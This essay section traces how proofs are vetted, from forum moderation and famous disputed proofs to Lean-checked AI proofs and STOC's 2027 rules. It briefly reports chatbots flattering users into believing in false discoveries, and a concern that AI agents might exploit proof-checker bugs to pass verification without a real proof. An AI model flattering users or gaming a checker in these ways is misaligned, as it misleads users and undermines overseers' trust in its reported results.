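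LessWrong has no endorsers, but since 2023 its moderators have screened newcomers' first posts and comments, and they list rejected ones publicly with a reason. They tell new users that a first post is a bit like a job application. In March 2025 the site adopted a policy that requires authors who use AI to add significant value beyond what the model produced. LessWrong suggests that they spend at least a minute on every 50 words. It also tells them to leave out anything they have not verified or do not understand, and to avoid the "stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant".

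The moderators were receiving many posts of one kind. Raymond Arnold, a member of the site's team, wrote in 2025 that ten to twenty new users a day were saying they had discovered an emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. Regular users wrote guides advising these people to open a new session with no memory of the earlier conversation and ask for a critical assessment there, because a model's assessment is unreliable after it has spent weeks encouraging someone.

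In a 2026 update, LessWrong admitted that moderators had applied the policy "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". The site's new editor has labelled blocks for AI-written passages, and its automatic detector ignores these blocks.

arXiv judges newcomers mainly by their connections, while LessWrong goes mainly by how their first post reads. A newcomer who writes clearly but has no contacts will find LessWrong easier to enter, though one who has a sound theorem and lets a language model write it up may find it harder. In *A Letter to the Editor*, a new member who had looked through the rejected posts worried about such borderline cases. The rule against posting what you do not understand is also awkward for proofs that a computer has checked but nobody can read. Lorell posted one in August 2026, but he was already a well-known contributor.

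### Deolalikar's claim about P and NP

Neither of the two most heavily disputed proofs of this period reached mathematicians through arXiv. On 6 August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, emailed a group of experts a paper of about a hundred pages in which he claimed to prove that P is not equal to NP.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most specialists expect the classes to differ, and a proof either way would win a million-dollar prize. Stephen Cook, who had posed the question in 1971, told colleagues that the claim looked relatively serious. Two days after the email, the complexity theorist Richard Lipton opened a discussion on his blog.

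The manuscript dealt with k-SAT. A k-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each involving k variables that can be true or false, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. When k is 3 or more, a fast method for k-SAT would give a fast method for everything in NP. Deolalikar argued roughly as follows:

1. Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi had shown in the 1980s that a certain logic can express everything a computer can decide in polynomial time. Its formulas build up a relation by applying the same rule again and again.
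2. Each application of the rule depends only on a small neighbourhood. If k-SAT were in P, the solutions of a formula would therefore have a fairly simple statistical description.
3. When a random formula has almost as many conditions as it can satisfy, its solutions split into a huge number of widely separated clusters. Within a cluster, many variables are frozen at one value. No simple description fits this, so k-SAT is not in P.

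Readers raised dozens of points, including complaints about the writing and doubts about whether the argument avoided known obstacles to such proofs. Two objections were decisive. One came from Immerman, who attacked the second step. The rule depends on small neighbourhoods only in a restricted form of the logic, where formulas build up sets of single elements and have limited access to their order. Deolalikar had translated the general case into the restricted one, but the translation destroyed the property he needed. Immerman concluded that the argument applied at best to a class much weaker than P. Lipton published Immerman's letter on 12 August, six days after the original email.

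The other decisive objection came from Ryan Williams and several others, who tried the argument on a different problem. In k-XORSAT, each condition specifies whether the number of true variables in a group of k must be odd or even. Random k-XORSAT formulas also have widely separated clusters and frozen variables. But the conditions are simultaneous equations, and eliminating one variable at a time solves them in about n³ steps for n variables. An argument from clusters and frozen variables would therefore imply that an easy problem is hard. This counterexample made a quick fix look hopeless, although it did not identify the faulty line.

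The mathematician Terence Tao thought minor changes would not save Deolalikar's proof, and major ones probably would not either unless someone added substantial new ideas. He still considered the general strategy worth further thought, at a calmer pace. Deolalikar said he would send a revised version to a journal, but he has not published a proof that specialists accept.

Deolalikar's proof stood for about a week, compared with eight for the false resampling theorem on LessWrong. This is probably mainly because Deolalikar's problem was famous. Like forum readers, Immerman, Tao and Williams had no duty to read the manuscript, and they would hardly have read a hundred pages by the same author about some minor lemma. A 2025 panel on peer review, which included the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, discussed the same problem that forum users complain of. Computational Complexity's *Our Days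 Are Numbered* (2025) describes long, specialised proofs with few qualified referees willing to check them carefully.

Experts also take a lot on trust. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he starts by assuming any new proof is wrong. But he gave up on fully understanding some of the most important results in his field, and relied on their authors and other people who he hoped had read the proofs.

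### Polymath

Lipton's readers collected the objections on the wiki of Polymath, an earlier experiment in doing mathematics through blog comments. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, had started Polymath in early 2009, in the same months that LessWrong users began arguing about decision theory. He asked participants to post small, half-formed ideas instead of working on them alone.

The first project was about a version of noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. According to the density Hales–Jewett theorem, if you mark any fixed fraction of the cells, however small, the marked cells must contain a complete line of a certain kind once the board has enough dimensions. The only known proof, from 1991, used advanced tools from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary one. By the physicist Michael Nielsen's count, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments over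 37 days, and by then they had essentially found one. They published the proof in the *Annals of Mathematics* under a collective pseudonym.

A later project began with Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Participants improved the argument step by step and, using a new method by James Maynard, lowered the bound to 246. Anyone could tell whether a comment had helped by checking whether it lowered the bound.

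Comment threads can therefore produce rigorous mathematics as well as criticise it. Gowers and Tao, both Fields Medallists, took part, which must have helped to attract people. Polymath also had the advantage that everyone agreed from the start on what they were trying to prove, whereas on LessWrong, Dai and Yudkowsky had to work out what a good decision theory was while building one.

### The abc dispute

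Expert criticism ended the argument about Deolalikar's proof, but it has not settled every dispute. The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor for which a + b = c. The product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c, but there are exceptions. In 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so the product is only 6. Even 6 raised to the power 1.2 is about 8.6, which is still less than 9. According to the conjecture, for any fixed power above 1, c is larger than the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

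In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers on his web page that he said contained a proof. They ran to more than 500 pages and relied on a theory with its own vocabulary, which he had developed largely alone over many years. For a long time, most specialists could say only that they did not follow it.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki and a colleague. In a report they wrote afterwards, "Why abc is still a conjecture", they objected to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, an inequality from which the rest of the proof follows.

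Mochizuki reaches the inequality by comparing measurements made in different copies of the same mathematical objects, including copies of the real number line. Scholze and Stix argued that such comparisons mean nothing until one fixes how the copies correspond to each other. Doing this consistently, they said, introduces extra factors large enough to make the inequality useless. They did not think small changes could rescue the strategy. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory and erased distinctions between the copies that the proof needs, so they had refuted only their own simplified version.

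The proof then passed peer review and appeared in 2021 in a journal published by Mochizuki's institute. He was the journal's chief editor, though he took no part in handling the papers. Scholze restated his objection that year in a review for a mathematical database, and most number theorists outside a small group still did not accept the proof.

The resampling error was easier to settle because Gillen and Harwood had a numerical counterexample that anyone could check. Scholze and Stix had no such counterexample. They said that a step did not follow, and Mochizuki said that anyone who understood the theory would see that it did. A technical objection can therefore last as long as a philosophical one if only a handful of people can judge it. But Mochizuki and his critics, unlike the two sides in the argument over the Bomb case, agreed that there was a definite answer to whether the corollary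 follows from the axioms of mathematics.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Software can answer such a question once someone has written the whole proof in a formal language. Lean is the most popular of these languages among mathematicians. An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

Thomas Hales's experience shows why writing proofs formally might be worth the effort. In 1998 he proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, but after years of work the referees would say only that they were 99% certain of the proof. He then led a project to write it out formally, which finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he says he values mathematics for its consistency and unparalleled reliability.

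By 2026, AI had made formal proof much easier. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor now uses AI-assisted formal proof to check his own research. His *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) links to instructions that colleagues who subscribe to a leading AI model can follow.

The largest test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to referee by reading. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They used four criteria:

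1. **The formal statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have shaped it to make the proof easier.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it successfully. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded 175,187 files and no errors.
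3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with the statement in Mathlib, and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers by other people in other programming languages.

The last criterion calls for more than one checker because checkers have faults. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that during 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and alternatives to it. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked to. He wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The community used it on Alpöge's files.

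This procedure removes much of the work that forum commenters and journal referees do. It also applies to agent foundations. Lorell's 2026 theorem about natural latents came with a Lean proof, so readers did not have to search it for a faulty step the way Gillen and Harwood had to with the earlier theorem.

Lean users still filter claims in discussion threads when the code is doubtful. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, someone who had earlier offered a supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis thanks a critic, admits to having misunderstood how Lean treats the domain of a function, says the first version was more like a sketch, and announces a rebuilt one. Similar exchanges take place on LessWrong.

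### Whether it is the right theorem

The first criterion is the hardest to automate. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But the example uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a subtler slip might leave a statement that is true and provable but different from the one its author meant.

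Some statements are also very long. In November 2026, the formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of its theorems. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of these did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume so.

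A committee of physicists and mathematicians met the same problem when it examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. In early November, its members explained that they had first checked that the definitions in the code matched the standard ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

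This was in effect a philosophical objection, and the committee could resolve it in weeks because physicists largely agree on what a Yang–Mills theory should be like.

Douglas and colleagues also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Proof checkers do not detect missing references, and forum readers are not much better at it, as the case of program equilibrium showed. Here it took experts who knew the literature to spot them. These experts had withheld the material from the public while they checked it, but after an argument about that decision they released everything they had and marked it as unassessed.

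### Simpler proofs

A correct proof is of limited use to other researchers if nobody understands it. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. Computer scientists had used it to show that many other problems are hard. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a method whose exponent is roughly n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than cn for any positive c, so the hypothesis is false.

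OpenAI's Lean proof established a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. By Wednesday of that week, Anthropic had released its own refutation, and two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted a proof, choosing simplicity over the best possible bound. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommends starting with O'Donnell's. An even simpler proof appeared a month later, and John D. Cook (2026) describes it in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

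These follow-up papers were also a form of review, because finding a shorter proof of a theorem requires working out which of its ideas are essential. Other researchers examined what the theorem means in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The result will not speed up anyone's software, but it matters because so many other theorems had assumed the hypothesis.

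In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven mathematicians who work on formal proof warned against treating correctness as the goal (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They described an AI system that formalised a result about packing spheres while a human team was still working on it. The team found the AI's code harder to clean up than to replace, so they threw it away. Avigad and colleagues think a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is valuable for what other people can build with it. They praised OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, which is about points in a plane, because mathematicians went on to use that work.

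By that standard, the forums did fairly well with Lorell's theorem, since readers soon strengthened it. But they have not yet produced a short, readable proof. O'Donnell and Kintali produced one for the exponential time hypothesis within days, though far fewer people work on natural latents.

### Who decides that a result matters

Mathematicians leave decisions about importance largely to editors, conference committees and hiring departments. STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has had to rethink how it makes these decisions. Its committee explains in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. People who write such papers might be unable to answer basic questions in front of an audience.

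STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. For 2027 the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without a change of rules. It therefore adopted several as an experiment:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must give their names, and every submission is public. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires authors to submit the paper to arXiv first.
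- Authors must send a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may all use AI but must disclose how they used it.

The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, even with the limit. If the 99 committee members wrote three reviews of each paper between them, each member would write about 50.

The videos need not look professional, but under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. LessWrong's rule against posting what you do not understand has a similar purpose, but the site does not require anyone to demonstrate their understanding on video.

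Departments that hire theorists have the same difficulty. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, who want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, along with any number of older ones, and to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works. In a January 2025 post, Fortnow had predicted that once machines could check proofs, referees would have more time to decide whether a theorem was worth publishing, but he did not foresee how many theorems they would have to consider.

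LessWrong doesn't have a limited number of places to fill, so karma can filter posts immediately and with almost no effort. STOC's system is slower and gives a small committee great influence over what theorists work on. But committee members have to consider papers by people they have never heard of, while forum readers can scroll past posts by unknown authors.

### Choosing definitions

None of these changes makes it much easier to judge a definition of agency. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition, but it can't check whether the definition matches the ordinary idea of an agent, because that idea is not in the code. Suppose one researcher defines an agent as anything whose behaviour maximises some utility function, and another requires an agent to respond flexibly to its surroundings. Lean would accept a proof that Shah's twitching machine is an agent under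 the first definition and could accept a proof that it is not one under the second, and both proofs would be correct.

Mathematicians have also disagreed about whether a counterexample refutes a theorem. In the 1750s, Leonhard Euler observed that for ordinary solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces seemed always to be 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used the history of this formula to show how mathematicians respond to such cases. Some said the theorem was false, while others changed the definition of a polyhedron to exclude the hollow cube. Both responses are logically consistent, and mathematicians chose between definitions according to what they could do with them.

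The theory of computation, which Altair took as his model for agent foundations, went through a similar stage. In the 1930s Alonzo Church proposed a formal definition of what can be calculated by a fixed procedure. Kurt Gödel found it unsatisfactory, but changed his mind after Alan Turing built a definition by analysing what a person can do with pencil and paper. Turing also proved that his definition and Church's covered the same calculations, although they looked nothing alike. This agreement was strong evidence that they had captured the everyday idea of calculation, though no theorem could prove it.

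Researchers in agent foundations can look for evidence of the same kind. Logical induction has some, because its single criterion unites many separate requirements. Functional decision theory has less, because philosophers who understand it reject its verdicts. The theory of natural latents is in between, because a computer has checked the proof of its main conjecture but cannot show that its definitions are the right ones.
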